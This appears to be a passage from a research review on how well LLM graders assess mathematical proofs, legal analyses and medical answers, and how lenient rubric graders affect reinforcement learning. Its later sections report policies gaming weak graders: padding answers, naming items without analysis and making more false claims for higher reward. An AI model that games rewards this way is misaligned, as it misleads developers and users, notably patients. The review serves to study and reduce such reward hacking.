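Newer graders have improved, but several still give scores that are too high. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven graders with experts on more than 1,300 university-level proofs. Four of the graders inflated the average score, by up to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 for Claude Opus 4.5 and up to 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%.

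In the most recent test, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in correct solutions to the USAMO 2025 problems, matching each error to a deduction in the marking scheme. The resulting 48 solutions probably still closely resemble the expected outline, which makes them a hard test for a grader that relies on that outline.

The main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's κ in which a disagreement of four marks counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. Every model scored below 0.70 when given the reference solution and marking scheme, and the best scored 0.53 without them.

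The direction of the errors varied between graders. Even after a majority vote over 16 runs with both aids, Kimi K2.5 gave on average 2.15 marks too many out of 7, Qwen3.5-27B gave 1.81 too many and Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.38 too many. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.62 too few and agreed best with the experts. The sample was small, at 48 solutions to six problems, and stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are better evidence of the kind of error graders make than of which grader is best now.

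To reduce the over-marking, Ospanov and colleagues had the model first write a defence of every possible mark from 0 to 7. In a separate role, the same model then rates how fair each mark is, and a selection rule allocates more of the ratings to the most promising marks. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut the average excess from 1.38 marks to 0.34 and raised agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's agreement barely improved, from 0.64 to 0.66.

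Graders do better when they only have to decide whether a proof passes. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested this on 200 solutions from IMO-GradingBench, counting 6 or 7 marks as a pass. The graders were given a reference solution but not the problem's marking scheme. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts on 85.5% of the solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%, and the much cheaper GPT-OSS-120B on 87.5%, or 85.1% on average over four runs. A grader that failed every solution would have agreed with the experts on 71.5%, because that share of the solutions got fewer than 6 marks.

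For training, the more important figure is the share of the grader's passes that are wrong. Grayzel measured this on all 1,000 solutions with three cheap graders. When a proof needed two of the three graders to pass it, experts had failed about a quarter of the accepted proofs. Requiring all three to agree lowered that share to about one in seven, but the graders also rejected more good proofs. The share can be higher for less familiar mathematics. In the 2025 round of *LemmaBench* (2026), which uses lemmas from research mathematics, experts upheld only 67% to 83% of the proofs that a model had accepted.

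### Why graders accept flawed steps

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, looked at how graders explain their mistakes and found two common patterns in all the models they tested. In one, the grader repeats the flawed reasoning word for word and declares it valid. In the other, the grader identifies a gap, supplies the missing argument itself, and gives the proof credit for it.

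Either could happen with the function problem. A grader might repeat "dividing both sides by x gives f(x) = x for every real x" without checking it. Or it might see the word "continuous", work out why f(0) must be 0, and award 3 marks for an argument that the solution doesn't contain. A more capable grader can fill such gaps more easily, so mathematical ability alone does not guarantee strict marking. Overall, though, the stronger models in the study accepted fewer flawed proofs than the smaller ones.

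Requiring a grader to check every step can make it too strict. Under one prompt that enforced strict step-by-step evaluation, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but also rejected many correct ones, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suspect that a grader working line by line can miss how a later part of a proof resolves an apparent problem in an earlier one.

Another prompt uses the grader's habit of filling gaps. It tells the model to repair the proof, then mark the original as incorrect if the repair was more than trivial. In the function problem, the grader would have to write out the missing argument for f(0) = 0, which should make the gap hard to overlook. No single prompt caught every error, so the researchers made 12 grading calls using several different prompts and accepted a proof if at least 8 calls passed it. This raised the balanced accuracy of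 Qwen3.5-35B on one set of proofs from 75.5% to 85.2%.

Model graders can also find real errors in research mathematics. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), a model-based checker reviewed 11 OpenAI preprints, each presenting a solution to a central problem in its field, and found mistakes that experts then confirmed. It did not use a formal proof checker. The confirmed mistakes don't show how many errors the checker missed.

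### What a proof checker settles

With a proof checker such as Lean, checking the steps of a proof requires no judgement. The author writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The flawed solution to the function problem would fail at its first step, whether or not it mentioned continuity, because Lean's rule for cancelling a factor from both sides of an equation requires a proof that the factor is not 0.

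An accepted proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may differ from the original problem. Suppose someone translates the function problem into Lean and writes the conclusion as "f(x) = x for every x other than 0". Division alone proves this, so Lean would correctly accept a proof of a weaker theorem. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, although this is usually much less work than checking the whole proof.

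Researchers who automate translation into Lean therefore measure separately how many translations Lean can process and how many of those also have the right meaning, as *AIProver* (2026) does. *AIProver* also distinguishes complete proofs from those that contain "sorry", a placeholder that lets Lean process a file with an unproved step.

A rejection is harder to interpret than an acceptance because the error may be in the translation. *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates proofs written in ordinary language into Lean, reported an error in 11 of 56 proofs that experts considered fully correct and marked another 4 as incomplete. *LeanPRM* (2026), which uses Lean to label steps in ordinary proofs as right or wrong, sorts the first error in each failed proof into ten classes. Four of these classes describe problems with the formalisation, such as a command that cannot complete a step automatically,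 rather than mistakes in the mathematics.

Lean also doesn't assess whether a proof is clear or explains its main idea. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) notes that proof quality has no objective measure, and its benchmark relies on approximate ones, including the verdicts of language models. A human or model would therefore still have to grade a criterion such as "explains why continuity is needed", even if Lean had accepted the proof.

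## How well do graders check legal analysis?

A legal argument runs in steps, as a mathematical proof does, but lawyers have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Whether a legal step holds often depends on how someone reads a statute or a set of facts, and qualified readers can disagree. American law students learn the steps as issue, rule, application and conclusion. They state the legal question, explain the rule that governs it, show whether the facts satisfy the rule, and draw the conclusion. German students learn nearly the same order.

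Applying the rule to the facts is probably the easiest step for a grader to misjudge. A grader can look for a provision by its number and compare the conclusion with a reference answer. To apply the rule, the writer has to connect each of its requirements with the right fact, and a confident paragraph can seem to do this when it doesn't. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) warn in *BenGER*, a benchmark of German case solutions, that fluent writing can mask a missing application step.

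### The right rule and the wrong fact

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a mock Thai bar exam that includes a question about a shareholders' meeting. A company has 100 shareholders, who own one share each, and 22 attend the meeting. Six vote for a dividend, four vote against and 12 abstain, and the chair declares the dividend approved. Section 1178 of the Thai Civil and Commercial Code requires the shareholders who attend to hold at least a quarter of the company's capital. These 22 hold less than that, so the meeting could not pass a resolution.

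The table compares the correct answer with two invented answers that cite section 1178 and state its rule correctly but apply it to the ten votes instead of the 22 shares.

| Step | Correct answer | Wrong fact, wrong conclusion | Wrong fact, right conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Did enough shareholders attend? | Did enough shareholders attend? | Did enough shareholders attend? |
| Rule | Section 1178, a quarter of the capital | Section 1178, a quarter of the capital | Section 1178, a quarter of the capital |
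| Application | 22 of 100 shares attended, which is too few | 10 of the 22 people present voted, which is enough | 10 of 100 shares voted, which is too few |
| Conclusion | The resolution is unlawful | The resolution is lawful | The resolution is unlawful |

The answer in the last column is right only by luck. If 30 shareholders had attended and ten had voted, the same reasoning would have led to the conclusion that the resolution was invalid, even though it met the attendance rule.

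Suppose the rubric has three criteria: "cites section 1178", "applies the attendance rule to the facts" and "concludes that the resolution is unlawful". A grader that only checks whether each element is present will give the lucky answer full marks, because it contains a sentence that applies the rule to some facts. As with the adrenaline dose, the rubric writer can prevent this by putting the fact into the criterion, as in "finds that the 22 shares represented are less than a quarter of the 100". This is harder when applying the rule requires a judgment, such as whether someone acted reasonably.

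### High marks for three failed judgments

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Part of its entrance exam is a two-hour paper in which candidates write a judgment on a set of facts. To pass, they need at least 50 of 100 points and no "cardinal" errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, each write one judgment on the 2025 exam case. All three models could use a database of legal commentary and earlier rulings.

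The official examining committee marked the judgments. GPT-4o then marked them using a prompt that contained the official criteria and a 12-point summary of the correct legal analysis. Each cell below shows the committee's mark first and GPT-4o's second.

| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the judgment (20) | 18, 15 | 10, 18 | 1, 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0, 28 | 0, 28 | 0, 28 |
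| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5, 27 | 8, 27 | 4, 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7, 10 | 5, 9 | 0, 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7, 8 | 7, 8 | 3, 8 |
| **Total (100)** | **37, 88** | **30, 90** | **8, 85** |

The marks differed most on legal provisions, where the committee gave every judgment 0 and GPT-4o gave every judgment 28. Provisions and facts together account for 78% of the extra points GPT-4o gave. The logic row is less comparable than the others because the prompt defined that criterion as the precision and clarity of the ruling.

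GPT-4o's grading seems to have gone wrong because it missed legal errors. The committee found that Claude's judgment misapplied several provisions and cited some that don't exist, but GPT-4o described the judgment's provisions as "correctly referenced".

A grader can also find an error but misjudge how much it matters, as GPT-4o did with Bielik's judgment. In the exam case, the contracting authority had rejected a bid because of an incomplete document. According to the answer key, Article 107(2) of the procurement law required the authority to ask for the missing part first. Bielik instead relied on Article 107(3) and treated it as a ban on adding documents. The committee said that Bielik had misidentified the core legal issue. GPT-4o also flagged the wrong paragraph, but labelled it a "minor discrepancy" and deducted two points. Closer reading or a better reference would not have helped,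 because GPT-4o had the right answer in its prompt and found the mismatch.

The prompt may have contributed. It defined the provisions criterion as correct selection, interpretation and application, but its instruction for using the answer key was to assess whether the reasoning, conclusion and required provisions "were included in the document". It also omitted cardinal errors, which would have disqualified all three judgments regardless of how many points they earned.

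GPT-4o was more generous to some models than to others, so subtracting a fixed number of points wouldn't correct its marks. The committee put GPT-4.1 ahead of Bielik by 29 points, while GPT-4o put it ahead by three and ranked Claude first. The judgments also looked legally valid at first, even to the committee.

This is a striking failure, but the sample is three texts about one case, and GPT-4o is an old model. Karp and colleagues did not have GPT-4o mark any judgment that the committee had passed, so it is unclear whether a good one would have scored higher. The committee also knew that models had written the judgments, because exam rules prevented blind marking, but its members said the texts were so far below human work that this made no difference. The study shows that a grader can have the correct analysis and still be badly wrong, but not how often this happens with current graders.

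### Agreement with attorneys' verdicts

Newer graders did much better in *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Practising attorneys wrote a rubric for each of the benchmark's 413 questions on US law, with about nine yes-or-no criteria on average. To choose a grader, the researchers had three attorneys and three models judge 341 criteria on 45 answers. They compared each model's judgments with the attorneys' majority judgment, under which 67.7% of the criteria were met.

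| Grader | Agreement | κ | False negatives, share of all verdicts | False positives, share of all verdicts | False positives, share of unfulfilled criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 0.715 | 7.0% | 5.6% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.4% | 0.726 | 9.7% | 2.9% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 0.708 | 10.3% | 3.2% | 10% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures, counting a criterion as unfulfilled when a majority of the attorneys judged it so. All three models rejected good content more often than they accepted bad content, whereas GPT-4o did the opposite in the Polish study. Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 because its errors were the most balanced and its pass rate was closest to the attorneys'. That is sensible for a leaderboard, but GPT-5.4 also accepted about one in six unfulfilled criteria, nearly twice the rate of the other two models.

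The models' κ was higher than the 0.644 between attorneys, but the two figures can't be compared directly. Drozdov and colleagues compared each model with the majority verdict of three attorneys, and each attorney with one other attorney. As in the Japanese medical study, a joint verdict is easier to match.

Suppose each attorney gives the right verdict on 90.9% of criteria and their errors are independent. Two attorneys would then agree on 83.5% of criteria, almost exactly the study's 83.4%. A majority of three would be right on 97.7%, and a fourth attorney of the same ability would agree with that majority on 89.0%. The models agreed with the majority slightly less often, on 86.5% to 87.4% of criteria. But attorneys' errors are probably not independent, and 341 criteria leave a margin of error of at least three or four points, so it is fair to conclude that the models were about as reliable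 as one attorney.

The questions also suited automatic grading. The writers kept a question only if its answer was objective enough for attorneys to agree on, and the rubrics specify which authorities an answer must cite. A grader can therefore often compare the answer with the criterion without working out the law. The benchmark excludes legal work that depends on strategy or judgement under uncertainty.

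Drozdov and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion and its sources check out. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the 13 models they tested, earned 85.4% of the available points but got only 42.9% of questions fully right. The missing elements were often substantive, such as a controlling authority or the central legal conclusion, yet a score that adds up points would make such answers look nearly correct.

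### When attorneys apply the rubric

Misleading scores can also come from the rubric itself, as many did in the medical tests with inserted errors. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this by having attorneys apply the rubrics.

The 30 tasks, such as redrafting a contract clause for a client, came from BigLaw Bench, a collection by the legal software company Harvey. For each task, the researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three quality levels. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience considered the differences realistic for junior lawyers' work. Attorneys then scored answers with Harvey's expert-written rubrics and also chose the better answer in pairs without a rubric.

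The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well each method recovered the intended order. It is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random orders. The correlation was 0.908 for pairwise choices and 0.150 for rubric scores. Comparing pairs also took less than half as long as rubric scoring. The gap was smaller for individual judgements. Pairwise choices favoured the better answer 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for rubric scores and 50% for guessing.

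The attorneys could tell the answers apart when they compared them directly, so the rubric scores must have missed much of what they noticed. The criteria may have covered content that all three versions included, or the attorneys may have applied them inconsistently. A review of legal grading by Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, gives some evidence for both. Attorneys who used the rubrics agreed with each other only moderately, and nobody had checked the rubrics against graded answers beforehand. Nagl also reports that GPT-5.4's correlation with the attorneys' orderings was lower when it used the rubric (0.20) than when it compared pairs (0.38).

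However, the intended order does not measure legal correctness. If the weakest version of an answer still contains the required rule and applies it properly, it deserves credit for that criterion, and equal scores would be right. *JudgmentBench* therefore shows that these rubrics were poor at ranking overall quality, but not that the individual verdicts were wrong. Pairwise choices also have a drawback. As Nagl notes, the writer can't tell from them which requirement an answer failed.

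### Is it enough to imply a provision?

Experts can also disagree about what counts as fulfilling a criterion. In the Thai study, three examiners trained by the Bar Council and 26 models marked the same 15 answers. They all had the question, the model answer and the official marking regulation.

In one question, a company had replaced its directors and registered the change, but the official gazette had not yet published it. Two former directors then bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. The seller can still demand payment from the company, because section 1023/1 prevents a company from using its directors' lack of authority against someone who dealt with it in good faith.

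One candidate reached this conclusion and explained that outsiders could not have known about the change before publication, so the law protected the seller. But the candidate never named section 1023/1. Three examiners gave the answer 1, 7 and 8 points out of 10. All three accepted the conclusion. The examiner who gave 1 point considered the omission decisive, while one of the others described the provision as "implicit but not named" and gave credit for the reasoning. The regulation allows up to 1 point for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but it doesn't specify which applies when the decisive provision is missing.

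The candidates omitted this provision in three of the 15 answers. On those three, 22 of the 26 models gave average marks of 5 or more, close to the two lenient examiners' marks. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near the strict examiner's marks, and it didn't do so consistently. Three answers is a very small sample, but the models' near-consensus shows a risk in choosing graders by their agreement with a panel. That method favours the majority's reading, even where the minority's reading is also legitimate.

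The disagreement also complicates one of the error types that Mahmoud and colleagues described, in which a grader treats inferred content as if the answer had stated it. Two of the three Thai examiners did something similar on purpose. A rubric writer can settle whether inferred content counts by choosing between "names section 1023/1" and "explains that the company cannot rely on the directors' lack of authority against a seller in good faith". The first tests whether the candidate can cite the law and the second whether the candidate understands it, and an exam may reasonably test both.

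The models made what looks more like a plain mistake on another answer, about which members of a partnership had to pay a supplier. Two examiners judged the conclusion wrong and gave 4 and 3 points. Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all marked the same conclusion as matching the model answer, but they deducted points for reasoning they rated as weak and gave similar marks of 4, 4 and 5.5. The marks alone would have suggested that the examiners and models largely agreed. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found the disagreement only because they had also collected the reasons for the marks.

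### A defensible answer by another route

A good legal answer can lose marks for taking an unexpected approach, just as a valid proof can when it departs from the marking scheme. The risk is greater in law because a question may have several defensible answers, and the reference solution usually gives only one.

German law protects candidates against this. As Nagl explains, the Federal Constitutional Court held in 1991 that examiners must not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate supports it with consistent and weighty reasons. The solution may still earn fewer points than a better-argued one. Examiners also must not count an error twice. If an early wrong decision makes a later step go wrong, they have to judge the later step against the candidate's earlier decision.

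A contract case makes Nagl's abstract example easier to follow. Suppose a rubric awards 4 points for deciding whether the parties made a valid contract and 6 for deciding whether the seller broke it. In the reference solution, the contract is valid. A candidate makes a defensible argument that the parties never agreed on the price. On that view there is no contract to break, so the candidate stops without discussing breach.

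A grader that looks for the expected content gives this answer at most 4 of 10 points, although nothing in it is wrong. Removing the other 6 points from the total doesn't solve the problem, because the candidate would then get full marks for a much shorter answer. Nagl concludes that the examiner has to decide how to make the two routes comparable.

If the candidate's argument against the contract is wrong, the examiner shouldn't separately penalise the missing discussion of the seller's breach, because it follows from that error. If the candidate accepts the contract but forgets to discuss the breach, they should lose the 6 points. The grader sees the same gap in all three cases, and a verdict of "not met" doesn't record the reason for it. Requiring the grader to quote its evidence would not help, because an omitted step has no passage to quote.

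Nagl recommends crediting the argument instead of the result if a dispute affects only the result, and writing separate criteria for each route if the dispute changes the later steps. Answers that take a route nobody foresaw should go to the examiner. This is more work than listing the contents of one reference solution, and the rubric writer still has to anticipate the main alternatives.

Some evidence suggests that graders have trouble with such answers. In *BenGER*, GPT-5.4-mini marked 45 case solutions using a reference solution, and three people marked each one without knowing who had written it. The model's scores correlated with the human average at 0.76, and its pass-or-fail decisions agreed with theirs at a κ of 0.60. Nagl, who also led that study, reports that the model and the human markers disagreed most on presentation and on results reached by a different route from the reference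 solution.

Human markers can give the same legal answer very different marks. Nagl and colleagues cite a German study by Hufeld in which 23 markers graded 15 beginners' exams. The highest and lowest marks for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18 with a pass mark of 4. A single human mark is therefore not enough to establish that a grader was wrong to reject an unusual solution.

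A more direct test would start with an answer whose quality is known, change one decision to a defensible alternative, adjust the later steps to match, and check that the grader still gives the answer the same credit. Nagl's review, which covers work up to October 2026, found no automatic grader of legal answers that anyone had tested this way.

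## When does the gap make rubric rewards unreliable?

Crediting mentions is most harmful in training, because the policy learns to produce whatever is rewarded. Suppose a user asks why haemoglobin concentration falls in a healthy pregnancy, and the policy writes six answers. Two correctly explain that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass, two falsely claim that the body makes fewer red cells, and two give no explanation. The answers are otherwise equally good, so their rewards can differ only on the criterion "correctly explains why haemoglobin concentration falls".

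The table shows the GRPO advantages under a grader that credits any explanation and under an accurate grader. The criterion's weight doesn't affect the advantages here, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

| Explanation | Answers | Verdict, any explanation | Advantage | Verdict, accurate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma rises more than red cell mass | 2 | met | +0.71 | met | +1.41 |
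| The body makes fewer red cells | 2 | met | +0.71 | not met | −0.71 |
| None | 2 | not met | −1.41 | not met | −0.71 |

As with the adrenaline dose, the lenient grader trains the policy to make a claim but not to choose the true one. If training removes the answers that give no explanation but doesn't change the ratio of true to false explanations, the share of false answers rises from a third to a half.

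In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified mathematical model of GRPO and found that when several answers earn the same reward, the one that was most probable at the start eventually takes over. This suggests that if a grader credits any explanation, the policy would settle on whichever one it already favoured, true or false.

An even more lenient grader can give a high score on a criterion when the required information or action is absent, which *MetaRubric* (2026) calls "vacuous credit." If the grader also credited the two answers that don't mention what the criterion requires, all six would earn the same reward and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

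Most graders fall somewhere between the two in the table. Let t be the share of right answers that a grader accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Rad and colleagues summarise the grader by the difference:

J = t − f

In their model, training moves the policy towards right answers whenever J is above 0, and grading errors only slow it down. When J is below 0, training moves the policy towards wrong answers. They tested this on Python programming tasks by adding random errors to the verdicts, and accuracy rose or fell as the model predicted.

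But the model leaves out answers that give no explanation, and these matter because wrong explanations can replace them during training. Suppose 10% of a policy's answers give the right explanation, 20% give a wrong one and 70% give none. The grader credits 90% of the right explanations, 60% of the wrong ones and none of the answers without an explanation. The mean reward is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.21. Answers with wrong explanations average 0.6, which is above this mean, so training makes them more common.

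If each kind of answer grows in proportion to how far its average reward exceeds the mean, wrong explanations rise from 20% to about 36% of all answers before they start to decline. J is 0.3 throughout, so right explanations eventually predominate. But a developer who stops training while the share of wrong explanations is still above 20% gets a policy that makes more false claims than it did before training.

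### Training with a weak and a strong grader

Mahmoud and colleagues used their four training runs to measure how much undeserved credit a policy received. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 prompts in medicine and 19,806 in science, with two runs in each field that differed only in the grader. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of the reference panel on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

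Every 25 training steps, the training grader and the panel's three models graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. The researchers then calculated the exploitation rate, which is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects:

E = (sum of w_k n_k u_k) / (sum of w_k n_k)

As before, w_k is the weight of criterion k. n_k is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check, and u_k is 1 if all three panel models reject it. The sums cover all criteria for the 300 prompts. If the grader newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with a weight of 5, the rate is 50%.

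| Field | Weak grader, first check | Weak grader, late in training | Strong grader, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

The rate showed no upward trend with the strong grader, but with the weak grader, most of the new credit late in training was undeserved. The rate leaves out criteria that the grader had already credited at the previous check, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the medical reward was undeserved.

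The starting value of 39% is roughly what the weak grader's ordinary errors would produce. Suppose a policy fulfils 25 of 100 criteria, and the grader misses 7 of those and wrongly credits 10 of the others, which is close to its measured error rates in medicine. It then gives 18 correct credits and 10 wrong ones, so 36% of its credits are wrong before training begins.

The rise to 65% is better evidence that training made the problem worse, but it has two possible explanations. The policy may have become better at writing answers that mislead the grader, or it may have run out of criteria it could learn to fulfil, so that errors made up a larger share of what was new. Both probably contributed. The weak grader's reward kept rising to the end or almost to the end of training, but the panel's reward for the same medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450.

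So the policy improved under the weak grader at first, then stopped improving, and the training reward did not show the change. Using a larger policy did not prevent this. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-grader medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel gave the larger models higher scores.

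Running three frontier models at every check is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability of those answers under the policy fell when the rubric was removed. This difference, which they call the self-internalization gap, shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric.

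In the weak runs, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training. In all four runs, it reached its best value within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide roughly when to stop training, but not to identify which of the policy's claims are false.

### Real gains on HealthBench

HealthBench provides a check that uses neither the training graders nor the panel. Mahmoud and colleagues had the two medical policies answer the same 1,000 conversations at regular points in training, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers against the physicians' criteria.

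| Training step | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 400 | 0.280 | 0.313 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The two runs were similar for the first 200 steps. After that, the policy trained with the weak grader lost about a fifth of its gain, while the other kept improving until step 350 and then held steady. The other policy's final gain was 0.10, about 60% larger than the weak-grader policy's 0.06.

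Both policies scored well above the base model, so a policy can learn something useful even from a lenient grader. But HealthBench also grades with a rubric, and about three quarters of the weight is on presence-based criteria. A higher score is therefore good evidence that the answers contained more of what physicians asked for, and much weaker evidence that the rest of the text was true.

### A higher rubric score and a worse answer

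The three panel models compared whole answers from the strong medical run's final policy and the untrained base model on 500 prompts. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they saw the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they didn't. The same models judged both times, so a difference in the judges' ability can't explain the reversal.

Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

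| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model was better only on completeness, the quality that presence-based criteria reward most directly. The weighted share of presence-based criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the weighted share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

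The policy improved most on criteria that a stock sentence can satisfy. Its pass rate rose 34.9 points on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, and 23.4 points on those that only require mention of a topic. The rate rose 12.5 points on criteria for specific assertions, which require a particular fact, and fell 6.3 points on criteria that forbid something specific, such as inventing eligibility rules.

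The answers also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different points in training and found that those meeting more presence-based criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01). The answers therefore seem to contain more errors because they make more claims, not because each claim is less reliable.

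The judges' instructions based the factual correctness rating on the number of false claims, with a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more. An answer with 2 false claims out of 20 would get about a 5, and one with 6 out of 60 would get a 1, although a tenth of the claims are false in both. The lower rating therefore doesn't mean that a larger share of the policy's claims are false. Counting errors is still reasonable in medicine, where a patient may act on any of them.

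In *Eat Your Precision*, one trained model won 44.0% of its comparisons with the base model under Mahmoud and colleagues' judging prompt and 84.6% under a different prompt. That model was trained on a different reward, so the result does not overturn the reversal, but the exact percentages clearly depend on how the judges weigh length against coverage. The most useful check would be to have physicians compare the answers without a rubric, but no physicians did this.

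The stronger grader reduced the loss of quality in both fields. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one, while in science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points. Even in science, the policy trained with the strong grader won only 37.6% of comparisons with its base model.

On HealthBench questions, the strong medical policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. This may be because its answers became only 1.7 times as long, compared with 2.8 times on the RubricHub prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the smaller effects on HealthBench with its larger share of absence-based criteria. But the policy never trained on those criteria, so they can't explain why judges who did not see them were less critical.

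The link between the mix of criteria and the decline in quality is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on a more balanced rubric to see whether the decline disappeared. They also trained each configuration only once, so their margins of error cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs. *Eat Your Precision* later found almost the same pattern in a new medical run, where the trained model won 3.1% of comparisons. Giving absence-based criteria more weight raised this only to 8.5%, so the weight imbalance is probably not the whole cause.

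### What a named item earns

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the experiment with two newer policies, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and trained each policy three times with each reward. It measured coverage with HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria and appropriateness with the physicians' consensus criteria, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

Training raised the 4B model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. A trained policy replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

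The size of the fall depends on which model grades. A judge from the same model family as the training grader measured a fall of 8.2 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from another family, measured 28.1. The share of physician criteria rewarding desirable content that the first judge passed but DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed rose from 27.5% before training to about 45% after. As in the weak runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, part of the policy's apparent success probably came from text that graders from one family accept too easily.

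Before training, the researchers also edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |

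This is the most direct measurement of how much a mention raises the score. The grader gave no credit for vague references to the topic, but it did give credit for a specific name with no supporting content. Removing the most important advice lowered the score by less than a paraphrase happened to raise it. A policy could therefore increase its score by dropping that advice and adding one name.

The same edit raised the reward by 2.4 points in general dialogue and 1.3 in writing, but lowered it by 0.8 in science, where the reward did not change for 195 of 300 edited answers. The science criteria required things like the derivation of a threshold energy, and an answer can't meet such a criterion just by mentioning the derivation.

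*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the weighted sum, because an answer that misses the most important criterion can make up the lost points on easier ones. When the researchers grouped the medical criteria, without changing their wording, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, appropriateness after training was 34.9 instead of 26.0. Halving the maximum answer length raised it only to 27.1.

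The grouping therefore helped more than shorter answers did. But it recovered only about a third of the loss, so the weighted sum can't be the only cause either. The policy still gained by adding material, because the reward summed the groups.

### Conditions for a misleading reward

These results fit a simple calculation. Suppose a policy can add a claim that bears on a criterion, and the claim is true with probability q. The criterion has a share w of the total weight. The grader credits a true claim with probability t and a false one with probability f, and leaving the claim out earns nothing. If the rest of the rubric deducts d on average for a false claim, adding the claim changes the expected reward by

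w(qt + (1 − q)f) − (1 − q)d

When d is 0, this expression can't be negative, so adding the claim never lowers the average reward. That holds even with a perfect grader, for which the expression is wq. A policy still earns more on average by giving an explanation with only a 10% chance of being correct than by leaving it out.

The advantage of a true claim over a false one is

w(t − f) + d

The policy learns to be right from the extra reward that a true claim earns over a false one. This difference disappears when the grader accepts false claims as readily as true ones and nothing else in the rubric penalises them. For the pregnancy criterion, with w = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.6, giving any explanation adds at least 0.12 to the expected reward, and giving a true one instead of a false one adds 0.06, so the incentive to give an explanation is at least twice as strong as the incentive to get it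 right.

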